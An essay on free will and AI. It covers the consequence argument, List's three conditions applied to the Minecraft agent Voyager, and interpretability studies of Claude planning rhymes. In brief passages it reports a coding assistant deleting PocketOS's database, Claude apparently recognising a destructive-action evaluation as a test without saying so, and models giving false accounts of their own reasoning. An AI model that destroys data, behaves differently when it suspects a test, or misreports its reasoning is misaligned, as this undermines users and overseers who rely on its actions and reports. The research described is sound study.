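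A chess program's comparison of moves affects what happens on the board, because the program will play different moves if a programmer changes how it scores positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes a first reaction to determinism, which is to think that our choices make no difference because earlier causes have already fixed the future. The chess program shows why this doesn't follow. One reader raised a related objection in the comments, that people who deliberate may be like a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is really on autoplay. Another replied that nothing the child does affects the game, whereas what happens in a person's brain almost always causes what the person does.

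In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) defined "can" in a way that applies to deterministic machines. In his example, three connected parts each hold a number, which starts at 0. Part 1's rule makes it send the signal 2. Part 2 adds this to its own number, which goes from 0 to 2 and never goes down, so part 2 will never hold the number 1. To find out what part 1 can do, McCarthy disconnects its output wire and asks what would happen if other signals came along it. A signal of 1 would have made part 2 hold 1, so part 1 can bring this about, but won't. Part 3 cannot, because the 2 from part 1 would arrive whatever part 3 sent.

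What a person can do depends on where one cuts the wire. If McCarthy cuts at the person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would do it. If he cuts further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, the person can't jump over the building but can still ride a unicycle, even without ever having learned. One could keep narrowing the definition until people can do only what they actually do. McCarthy thought there was no single best place to stop, and that people use several of these senses of "can", sometimes in one sentence.

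### The consequence argument step by step

Van Inwagen's consequence argument uses a strict sense of having a choice. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, discuss the version from his 1983 book, in which N(p) means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. It relies on two rules:

- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then N(p).
- Beta: if N(p), and N(if p then q), then N(q).

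Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before there were human beings, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be the statement that Maria opens a game of chess by moving her king's pawn. If determinism is true, the argument goes like this:

1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, then Q is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (This rearranges step 1.)
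3. N(if P, then if L then Q). (From step 2, by Alpha.)
4. N(P). (Nobody has a choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if L then Q). (From steps 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.)
7. N(Q). (From steps 5 and 6, by Beta.)

Maria therefore had no choice about moving the pawn. The same argument applies to a chess program if P describes the board and the computer's memory before the search, and L describes the code and the workings of the processor. But if determinism is true of Maria as well, anyone who uses the argument to show that the program could not have done otherwise has to accept the same conclusion about her.

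Compatibilists who think that people can do otherwise in a deterministic world usually reject step 4 or step 6. Some say that if Maria had moved a different pawn, the past would have been different, and others say that the laws would have been. They mean that she can do something she would have done only if the past or the laws had been different, not that she can change the past or break a law. Cyr and Gilley consider this a real drawback, because most people think that what has already happened limits what they can do now.

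Others question Beta. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson described a coin that nobody tossed, though somebody could have. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody could have made sure of heads. The same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because they could have tossed it. Alpha and Beta together imply that nobody had that choice. Defenders can repair the rule by making N stricter, so that N(p) holds only if p is true in every course of events open to the agent. The coin might have landed heads if someone had tossed it, so the example no longer works. *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) makes the more modest criticism that the examples people might give to support the inference principle either fall short or assume what they are meant to prove.

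McCarthy and Yudkowsky do not say which step they would reject, but we can work it out. Suppose that Maria has a choice about something if one of the actions she is comparing would make it false. Then she has no choice about the remote past or the laws, because no chess move would change either. She does have a choice about moving the king's pawn, because she is comparing it with other moves. Steps 4 and 6 are true and step 7 is false, so Beta fails for this sense of "choice".

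Van Inwagen could reply that he meant "could" in a different sense. He was asking what Maria can do given every fact about the past, and a planner's picture of its options leaves most of those facts out. McCarthy himself says that Result(a, s) is an approximate situation, not a full state of the world. So he and Yudkowsky offer another meaning of "could", on which the consequence argument's conclusion would be false, but they don't refute the argument itself.

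There are good reasons to want that other meaning. McCarthy remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices, in the sense of things they could achieve if they tried, not the kind of freedom that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics. A planner also needs this meaning to plan. But it is very easy to satisfy. Suppose a bug makes a chess program always play the first legal move on its list, whatever the scores are. The program would still mark thirty moves as reachable, and each would still lead to its result if the program played it. The early compatibilists' test had the same problem with Luke, the man with agoraphobia.

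### A machine that branches when seen from above

List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, requires a stronger sense of "could" than this. He gives the example of a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata perfectly but freezes at an audition. She has the general ability, but she can do little to play better at that moment. List thinks that free will requires that doing something else be really possible for the agent, and that this is compatible with determinism in physics.

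His argument depends on the difference between describing a system in full detail and describing it more coarsely. Imagine a sealed box with a screen that reads READY. Inside, the mechanism is in one of two microstates, a or b, which look the same from outside. Microstate a always leads to the screen showing X, and b always leads to Y. The possible histories of the box are:

- In full detail: a then X, or b then Y.
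- From outside: READY then X, or READY then Y.

List calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some time also match from then on. The box's detailed histories meet this definition because they differ from the start, but its coarse histories don't, because both begin with READY and then separate. So the box is deterministic at the detailed level and indeterministic at the coarse level, even though the detailed state fixes everything about the coarse one.

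List thinks that people are like this box. Many arrangements of particles could make up the same state of mind, such as wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen. Physics may allow only one future for each arrangement, while the state of mind, together with the person's visible surroundings, is compatible with several. An incompatibilist needs a further assumption linking physics to agency to get from "only one future is physically possible" to "only one action is possible for the agent", and List rejects that assumption. In *What’s wrong with the consequence argument*, he accuses van Inwagen of making a category mistake by mixing facts about physics with facts about what agents can do.

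List also appeals to how people use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer held that it always means "can, in view of" something. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport but may not be able to in view of her bank balance. List argues that when people say Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean that he could have in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle in his body.

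### Is the branching only missing detail?

The most common objection to List is that the branching comes from leaving information out. The box in the example was in microstate a or b all along. If it was in a, it was always going to show X, and the second branch appears only because the person looking at the screen doesn't know this. Yudkowsky takes this view of a coin that has already landed. The coin shows either heads or tails, and being unsure which is a fact about the observer.

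One of List's three replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* is that scientists should accept that whatever their best theories describe, at any level, is real. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, but it would be absurd to conclude that it doesn't exist. The sciences of human behaviour describe people as having several options, so List thinks there is as much reason to believe in those options as in unemployment.

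He next replies that the objection only repeats what he has already granted, that the microstate fixes what happens. Calling the coarse level indeterministic is a claim about coarse states, and it is true because READY does not fix what comes next. He also argues that there may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that one can consistently describe a world with endless levels, deterministic at the even-numbered ones and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones. In such a world, it would make no sense to ask whether things are deterministic when every detail is included.

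A critic could accept that the behavioural sciences need to mention options, but say that these are only the options people believe they have. List answers that decision theorists already distinguish the options someone has from the smaller set she has in mind. The same difference exists in a chess program that discards some legal moves without examining them.

These replies defend the claim that the coarse description branches, but it is less clear that they give anyone the ability to take the other branch. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, imagines a woman, Afia, who wants a drink of water. Her desire could have consisted in either of two physical states, one that leads her to get up and one that leads her to stay where she is. We later learn that she got up, so she must have been in the first state. Menges thinks it is natural to say that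 Afia could have done nothing to avoid getting up. He allows that she could have done otherwise in List's sense, but thinks this leaves out an important everyday sense of the phrase.

Cyr and Gilley add that if the box was in microstate a, it could have shown Y only if it had been in b, and so only if the past had been different. List would then be giving up the assumption that the past is fixed, as some older compatibilists did, without explaining why his way of doing so has fewer drawbacks. Cyr and Gilley also reject the charge of a category mistake, because it makes sense to ask whether anyone had a choice about an electron being in a particle collider. Someone may have pressed the button that put it there.

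Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, rebuilds van Inwagen's argument within List's own framework. The early physical state of the universe, the laws of physics and the way physical states fix mental ones together entail what an agent does. The agent has no choice about any of the three, so by van Inwagen's rule Beta she has no choice about what she does. Birch assumes that nothing is possible for an agent unless it is also physically possible. He admits that List could deny this, though he expects many compatibilists to accept it. He objects that List's definition, on which only the coarse past limits what an agent can do, assumes compatibilism and so cannot be used to argue for it. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a simple probabilistic model, based on assumptions that List accepts, to argue that physical determinism rules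 out alternatives for agents.

List has shown that a system can be deterministic at one level but not at another. This isn't enough for free will, since the box's coarse history branches but the box chooses nothing. List agrees that free will also requires goals and control over what one does. So his case depends mostly on his first reply, that the best explanations of human behaviour treat people's options as real.

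He accepts that people would lack free will if psychology itself turned out to be deterministic. By that standard, an ordinary chess program lacks free will too. It is deterministic even when described coarsely, because the position, the scoring method and the depth of the search fix its move. An engineer could change this by having the program break ties according to a hidden clock. The coarse description would then allow more than one move, but it is hard to believe that the program would be any freer.

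### Frankfurt's case and the chess program

Even if all these replies fail and nobody in a deterministic world could have done otherwise, people might still be responsible for what they do, as Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black suggests. Suppose Jones steals something while Black watches, ready to interfere. His readiness doesn't help explain why Jones stole, because Jones would have stolen for the same reasons and in the same way if Black had been away.

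A chess program could be in a similar situation. Suppose an operator wants it to exchange queens and installs a second program that will replace any other move before it reaches the board. The chess program compares its options, finds that exchanging queens scores best and plays the exchange, so the second program does nothing. No other move could have reached the board, but the move has the same explanation as it would have had without the second program.

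The operator can find out in advance what a deterministic chess program will play by running a copy on the same position. Black would need a similar way to predict what Jones will do, but critics object that a human version of the story that relies on such a method assumes determinism.

List keeps the requirement that an agent have alternatives. He suggests distinguishing what an agent cannot do because of its own state from what it cannot do because of its surroundings, and Black can count as part of Jones's surroundings. He and Dennett also disagree about Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. Dennett thinks Luther was fully responsible even though he could not have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have renounced his views, but only by betraying his values, which he was not prepared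 to do.

If Frankfurt is right, people could deserve blame even if the consequence argument is sound. Cyr and Gilley call philosophers who hold this position source compatibilists. "It could not have done otherwise" would then be a poor reason to excuse a machine. There are better reasons to excuse a chess program. McCarthy thought that praise and blame require more structure than his simple free will, including some representation of good and bad actions or outcomes. A chess program can work out that a move loses a rook, but it cannot represent that a move might hurt someone.

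## A Minecraft agent judged by three conditions for free will

In 2023, a team from NVIDIA, Caltech and three other American universities built Voyager, a program that set its own tasks in the video game Minecraft. A chess programmer decides in advance that the program should try to win, but Minecraft has no fixed goal or story. Players explore a landscape of blocks, gather materials and make tools, usually starting with wood and working up through stone and iron to diamond. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described how the program did this without human help. Two years later, the program became a leading example in an argument that some AI systems have free will.

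### How Voyager worked

Voyager relied on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and did not retrain it. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes Voyager as three agents: one proposes tasks, one writes code and one checks the results. Ordinary software passed text between them, in a loop that went roughly like this:

1. The software sent GPT-4 a description of the character's possessions, surroundings, health and hunger, with lists of the tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 replied with a new task, such as making a stone shovel.
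2. The software searched a library of stored skills for the five most relevant to the task.
3. GPT-4 received these skills and wrote a short program to control the character.
4. The software ran the program in the game and sent back any error messages, along with reports such as that an iron chestplate needed seven more ingots.
5. Another copy of GPT-4, acting as a critic, judged whether the character had completed the task. If not, it suggested what to try.
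6. If the task had succeeded, the software stored the program in the library as a new skill. If not, GPT-4 revised the program, and after four failed rounds the software asked for a different task.

GPT-4 once wrote code to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The game returned an error, and the next version of the code made a wooden axe. Alexander's blue-shooting robot, by contrast, fired at the same hologram on every visit.

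Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier methods of turning a language model into an agent, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods (3.1 times in the journal version of *Voyager*), and travelled 2.3 times as far. Two of the other methods never made even a wooden tool. The third, AutoGPT, breaks a large goal into smaller ones. The table shows how many rounds AutoGPT and Voyager took, on average over three runs, to reach each kind of tool.

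| System | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (in one run of three) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

The team also removed or replaced parts of Voyager to see which mattered. When tasks were chosen at random instead of by GPT-4, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items, because some tasks were too hard if they came too early. Without the critic, it discovered 73% fewer. Even the complete system made mistakes. It sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game at the time, and its code tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

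Voyager couldn't see the screen and worked only inside a game. Agents in 2026 can use images as well as text, run commands on real computers and work on one job for hours, sometimes in large groups. The assistant that deleted PocketOS's database was one of these newer agents. Their basic design is still similar to Voyager's. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes a language model that acts by writing commands for its tools and perceives through information that other software adds to its prompt.

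### List's three conditions

List judges people, animals and machines by the same three conditions. He thinks that something has free will if it meets all of them, and lacks it otherwise:

- Intentional agency: it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

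A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that mental state, the person would not have acted in that way.
2. With the same mental state, the person would have acted in that way even if the circumstances had been slightly different.

When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, List regards her intention as a better explanation than the exact state of her neurons, even though her brain carries out the intention. Without the intention, she would have kept her arm down, and with the same intention at a similar meeting, she would have raised it. If a few neurons had fired differently, she would probably still have intended to vote yes and raised her arm, so the action depended less on their exact state than on her intention.

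List ascribes free will to something only where describing it as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than a description without agency does. He adds this rule to avoid ascribing free will to thermostats, and he also uses it to exclude the chess computer.

List uses an example about taxis to show why he thinks people pass. One driver takes a passenger to Victoria Station, and the next day another takes him to King's Cross. List says a purely physical account of the two journeys would be hugely complicated and hardly show what they had in common. It is much easier to say that each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

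Unlike Dennett, List treats this kind of explanatory success only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence of the ability to drive but not the ability itself.

### Martela's claim and the Spitenik drone

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied List's conditions to Voyager in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025). He concluded that the only viable way to explain Voyager's behaviour is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that Voyager and his other example, a fictional assassin drone called Spitenik, both seem to meet all three conditions. He also says that the result applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

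Martela calls this functional free will. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explained that something has it if an outside observer can understand what it does only by assuming that it makes free choices. He contrasts it with physical free will, in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes. He doesn't claim that Voyager has physical free will or is conscious.

List finds this approach broadly consistent with his own, but he only offers criteria for free will in AI and does not argue that any current system meets them. He also rejects the label "functional" because it could suggest that Voyager has a lesser kind of free will and that real free will is physical. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so looking for a physical kind would be a mistake even in people.

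Spitenik can illustrate Martela's argument but can't provide much evidence for it, because the drone is fictional and its inner workings are made up. Voyager is a better test, since Wang and colleagues reported both how it worked and what it did.

### Did Voyager have goals?

Voyager pursued a task, checked the result and tried something else if it failed. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* likens this kind of loop to the cycle psychologists use to describe intentional action. But the criteria for being an intentional agent may be too easy to meet. List and Philip Pettit had earlier proposed that an agent needs states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how those surroundings should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. *Instrumental Robots* observes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, probably has all of these.

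Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that language models lack the kind of intentionality that responsible agency requires. Intentionality is the property of being about something. Keshet says that when a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about the dog for that person. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning but not mistaken. He thinks language models are like the thermometer because they learn statistical relations between words without access to what the words refer to.

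Voyager's words had some connection to things outside the text, though only to things in a game. When GPT-4 wrote code that referred to an acacia axe, the game rejected the code and GPT-4 revised it. List also cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and times. Keshet could reply that a unit can track a place without the place meaning anything to the system. That reply would protect his position, but it would also mean that no success in Minecraft could count as evidence against it.

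A different objection is that Voyager's highest goal came from its makers. Each request for a task included a line the researchers had written: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports critics' view that such systems have no goals independent of their prompts. List considers the related complaint that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He answers that they may have free will while they are active, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent while its agency is dormant. This explains why Voyager could have free will even though someone had to start it, but does not address the fact that someone else chose its goal. His three conditions allow for that, because none requires an agent to have chosen its own ultimate goals.

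### Options and randomness

List thinks that anything we explain as an intentional agent must have options. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter considered the parties in light of those preferences and picked one, but could have picked another. If we explain Voyager's shovel in the same way, we assume that Voyager could have done something else. The second condition therefore adds little to the first. Inferring that an agent has options because our explanation assumes them is also reasonable only if the explanation is right.

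Voyager's design did not require GPT-4 to list several tasks and work out the consequences of each before replying with one. McCarthy required a comparison of results, so by his standard it is doubtful that Voyager chose its tasks. List's standard is looser, since he counts anything from slow deliberation to quick instinct as evaluating one's options.

Randomness in the language model does little to explain Voyager's alternatives, because Voyager ran with almost none. A model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely one. Wang and colleagues used zero for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1 to get more variety. If freedom came from randomness, Voyager would have had a little freedom when it proposed a task and none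 when it wrote code.

Keshet and List agree that unpredictability is the wrong test for free will. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output less determined without making it the system's own. List says his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant because they know his preferences, but that the choice is still up to him.

### Did its intentions make a difference?

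Voyager's tasks were pieces of text, which makes it fairly easy to apply the two counterfactuals. Suppose its task was to make a compass. If the task had been to make a golden sword, Voyager would presumably not have made a compass at that point, so the first counterfactual seems true. To check the second, someone would have to give Voyager the same task in different circumstances.

Wang and colleagues did something close to this. They emptied Voyager's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks: to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts, averaging between 18 and 21 rounds per task. None of the three earlier methods completed any of the tasks within 50 rounds. Since Voyager had learned its skills elsewhere, the task is a better explanation of what it ended up making than any fixed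 sequence of movements would be.

But a car's navigation system would pass the same test. If the driver enters a new destination, the route changes, and if the car starts from another street, the system still finds a way to the same place. The counterfactuals can show that some state guides behaviour, but not that the state is an intention. The case for Voyager having free will therefore depends heavily on whether it is an intentional agent.

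List says that any free will would belong to the whole AI system, not to the computer that runs it. For Voyager, this includes GPT-4, the skill library and the software that connects them. AutoGPT failed every time it tried to make a compass without Voyager's library, but succeeded in two attempts out of three when the researchers gave it the library. A person can teach someone else a skill, but cannot hand over a memory that the other person can use at once. The people who assemble these agents partly decide where one ends and another begins.

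### Could researchers explain its free will away?

List denies free will to a chess computer because there is an adequate and arguably simpler explanation of it without agency. He adds that if an AI system were too complex for such explanations to be practical, we could say of it what we say of people. This seems to make free will depend on ignorance. Suppose researchers learned to explain GPT-4's circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out particular operations, and could follow every step from a prompt to a task. Voyager would behave exactly as before, so it would be strange if it lost its free will because someone had learned how it worked.

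List's rule need not have this result, because it compares the quality of explanations. He says that describing a system's algorithm doesn't make it incorrect to describe the system as an agent. A circuit-level account might explain how Voyager made one compass, just as neuroscience might one day explain one taxi journey, but still not show what many different ways of making a compass had in common. If a description in terms of goals showed this better, Voyager would pass List's test however much researchers knew about its circuits.

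The researchers could instead discover that GPT-4 matched each situation to a stored passage from a Minecraft guide and copied the next step. This would be much like the table of moves that McCarthy contrasted with a program that looks ahead. A description without goals would then be better. Since List treats explanatory success only as evidence, he could say that Voyager never had free will and that the earlier evidence was misleading.

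Martela's definition has more trouble here because it depends on what the observer knows. In ZME Science, he says that something has free will if an observer must assume it makes free choices to understand its behaviour. A child watching the game might need that assumption even if an engineer with a full account of the circuits did not. Martela could avoid this by asking what the best possible explanation would assume, but he would then have to show that no explanation of Voyager is better than one that assumes free choices.

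The same rule applies to people. In a 2020 debate with Gregg Caruso, a philosopher sceptical of free will, List accepted that a new theory could defeat his case for free will if it properly explained human behaviour without treating people as making choices. A map of every neuron would not be enough by itself, because it might not explain why both taxi drivers took their passenger where he wanted to go.

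It is still unclear what makes one explanation better than another. An explanation can be more accurate but too long to use, or short but slightly wrong. Voyager can also be usefully described by the loop its software runs, without mentioning circuits or desires. An observer might say that Voyager got discouraged and abandoned a task, when the software had counted four failed rounds. The loop explains well when Voyager tries again, stops or stores a skill, but not why GPT-4 chose one task over another. That choice clearly mattered, since Voyager found much less when tasks were random.

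One could explain the tasks by saying that GPT-4 produced what an experienced player would plausibly write. This explanation still mentions goals, but they belong to an imagined player, not to Voyager. It accounts for the copper sword fairly well, because a model trained on text about many games could easily mix the games up. The hypothesis that Voyager had a goal and a false belief about Minecraft accounts for the sword fairly well too. The results in *Voyager* aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that any judgement about whether a system is an agent has to consider both its architecture and its behaviour. Martela's claim that there is only one viable explanation therefore seems too strong, and List was right to be more cautious.

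### Does free will require consciousness?

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think that even a system that clearly met List's conditions might lack the free will that matters for responsibility. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts his conditions as necessary but not as sufficient, and distinguishes three levels:

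- Functional autonomy: a system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without a human being directing it as it goes.
- Strong free will: it can also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values.
- Moral responsibility: it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

Voyager would have only functional autonomy. It could switch from a shovel to a sword, but it had no procedure for evaluating whether discovering new things was worth doing. *The Pragmatist Approach* argues that List's conditions describe only this first level. It adds that strong free will requires consciousness, because a system can care about values only if it has feelings, including emotions such as guilt and pride. On this view, no current AI system has strong free will.

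List leaves consciousness out of his definition of free will. Observers can establish whether something has goals, options and control, whereas consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be that thing. He thinks free will and consciousness could each exist without the other. A philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, could meet his three conditions. A being that had experiences but could not choose or control anything would be conscious without having free will. Humans and many other animals may have both, but he takes this to be a fact about those creatures, not part of what free will means. He also prefers definitions that don't build in answers to other disputes.

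Someone who believes that intentions require consciousness won't accept the zombie example, because they think the zombie intends nothing. But the Sharif argument also relies on a disputed premise. A program might drop its main goal after finding that it conflicted with several others, much as Alexander's Bob changed his sentences when he saw that they were inconsistent, and it isn't obvious that the program would need feelings to do this. *The Pragmatist Approach* could reply that the change would not really be based on values, but that reply assumes that valuing something must involve feeling. The paper also cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. These experiments are evidence of how people use the concept of free will, but people could be wrong about what it requires.

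List calls free will an emergent phenomenon, meaning one that arises from physical processes but isn't reducible to them, and he argues that intentions cause actions. *The Pragmatist Approach* misdescribes him in another of its criticisms, where it says that he rejects emergence and treats descriptions of agents as convenient summaries with no causal role.

### Free will and blame

The Sharif philosophers also worry that companies will escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. List's theory doesn't support that excuse, because List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. Great apes plausibly have goals, options and control, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. Whether responsibility requires consciousness too is disputed. Even if Voyager had free will, that would not make it responsible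 for its actions or excuse its developers.

Martela agrees that free will is not enough for responsibility, although Aalto University reports that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents. In ZME Science, he compares an AI agent to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. Similarly, the developer of a drone "still carries the main responsibility". The comparison supports correcting an AI system's behaviour, but needing correction doesn't make the system guilty, any more than it did the dog that took the sausage.

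In his reply to List, Caruso grants that people pursue goals, that their intentions sometimes cause their actions and that they make choices in some sense. But he denies that they have the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame, because who they are and what they do ultimately result from factors beyond their control. If he is right, Voyager could meet all three of List's conditions and still not deserve blame, and the same would be true of the people who built it.

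List's view leaves more room for a system like Voyager to become responsible. Suppose it shared a Minecraft world with other players and took apart a neighbour's house for planks. A chess program can't represent this as wrong, but GPT-4 can explain why people object to theft, so it may have some of the abilities that moral thought requires. Voyager's design made little use of them, because the prompts set GPT-4 the goal of discovering as much as possible and included nothing about other players' property.

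## A language model that plans a rhyme

Voyager kept its tasks as plain English text, but its makers could not look inside GPT-4 to see what had produced them. Anthropic's researchers have that access to the company's own models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

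A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could rhyme by writing most of a line without regard to the ending and then finding a last word that rhymes and makes sense, or by picking the last word first and writing towards it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, but found that it did.

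### Suppressing "rabbit" and adding "green"

The network turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single unit is involved in many unrelated computations. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the first, using 30 million units called features. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a sound, a word or a topic. The team could then trace which features had led to the word "rabbit".

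The trace led back to the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line had activated features for that sound, and these had activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit".

The trace came from an imitation of the model, so the team checked it by changing activations in the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

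The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated other features that are usually active before comparisons, and these made "like" more probable. With "rabbit" suppressed, the comparison disappeared and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. Some of the lines were strained, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

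The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the imitation network may have missed some of the plans. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. So the study is good evidence that this model can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

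### Planning in other models

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the same couplet to test Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the assistant that deleted PocketOS's database. They trained one copy of the model to translate activations into English and another to translate English back into activations. The English description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then translated both versions back and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and one line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

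Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, and added it to a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in every model. To test whether the earlier words of the second line led up to its rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model for the missing word. Its answer had the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. They concluded that even the smallest models plan.

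Two other teams were more cautious. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call an internal state a plan only if it causes the model to write both a particular later word and the words that lead up to it. The largest model in their main tests, with 14 billion parameters, had states that met both conditions over a very short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it had a state for "accountant" that made it write "an" instead of "a". It did less well with couplets. Steering could change the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the old line did.

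In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that they could often read the coming rhyme from a model's activations at the line break. But changing those activations substantially affected the rhyme in only one of the models they tested, Google's Gemma-3-27B. The others used the last word of the first line throughout, much as a person might look back at it when nearing the end of the second.

This matters for the more positive result, because Maar's team mostly made their changes at the last word of the first line, which may alter what the model has to rhyme with without altering any plan. Being able to read a later word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model planned it either. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its later numbers from its activations, but the model has no need to plan them. The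 evidence that a model picks its rhyme in advance is therefore good for a few larger models and weaker for small ones.

### How Claude explained a sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features inside the model estimated the sum at about 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

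The model's explanation describes the method children learn at school, not the one the researchers had traced. The researchers think this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing them. The coding assistant's "I guessed instead of verifying" may likewise imitate what people say after such mistakes.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make a certain kind of decision, then asked them in a separate conversation about the preferences they had acquired. The models learned the behaviour first, and their descriptions began to match it only much later in training. The match eventually became fairly good, although nobody had trained the models to describe themselves. The paper also distinguishes a report that is accurate from one that is accurate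 because of the state it describes. A model could have learned the right words separately, as someone might correctly call themselves stubborn only because their family always says so.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence that models can do better than this. Researchers trained a model on a fixed set of explanations while its behaviour drifted away from them, and the model came to describe its own behaviour better than the explanations did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that self-reports can change with the wording of the question and that models can confidently give wrong explanations. It adds that targeted training fixes some of these failures, so they may not be permanent.

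Models also leave things out of what they write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. English translations of its activations suggested that it took the situation for a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this down. The translations can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model was reading.

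People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. A false explanation therefore doesn't rule out having acted for a reason, but an observer needs other evidence of what that reason was.

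### Anscombe's question "why?"

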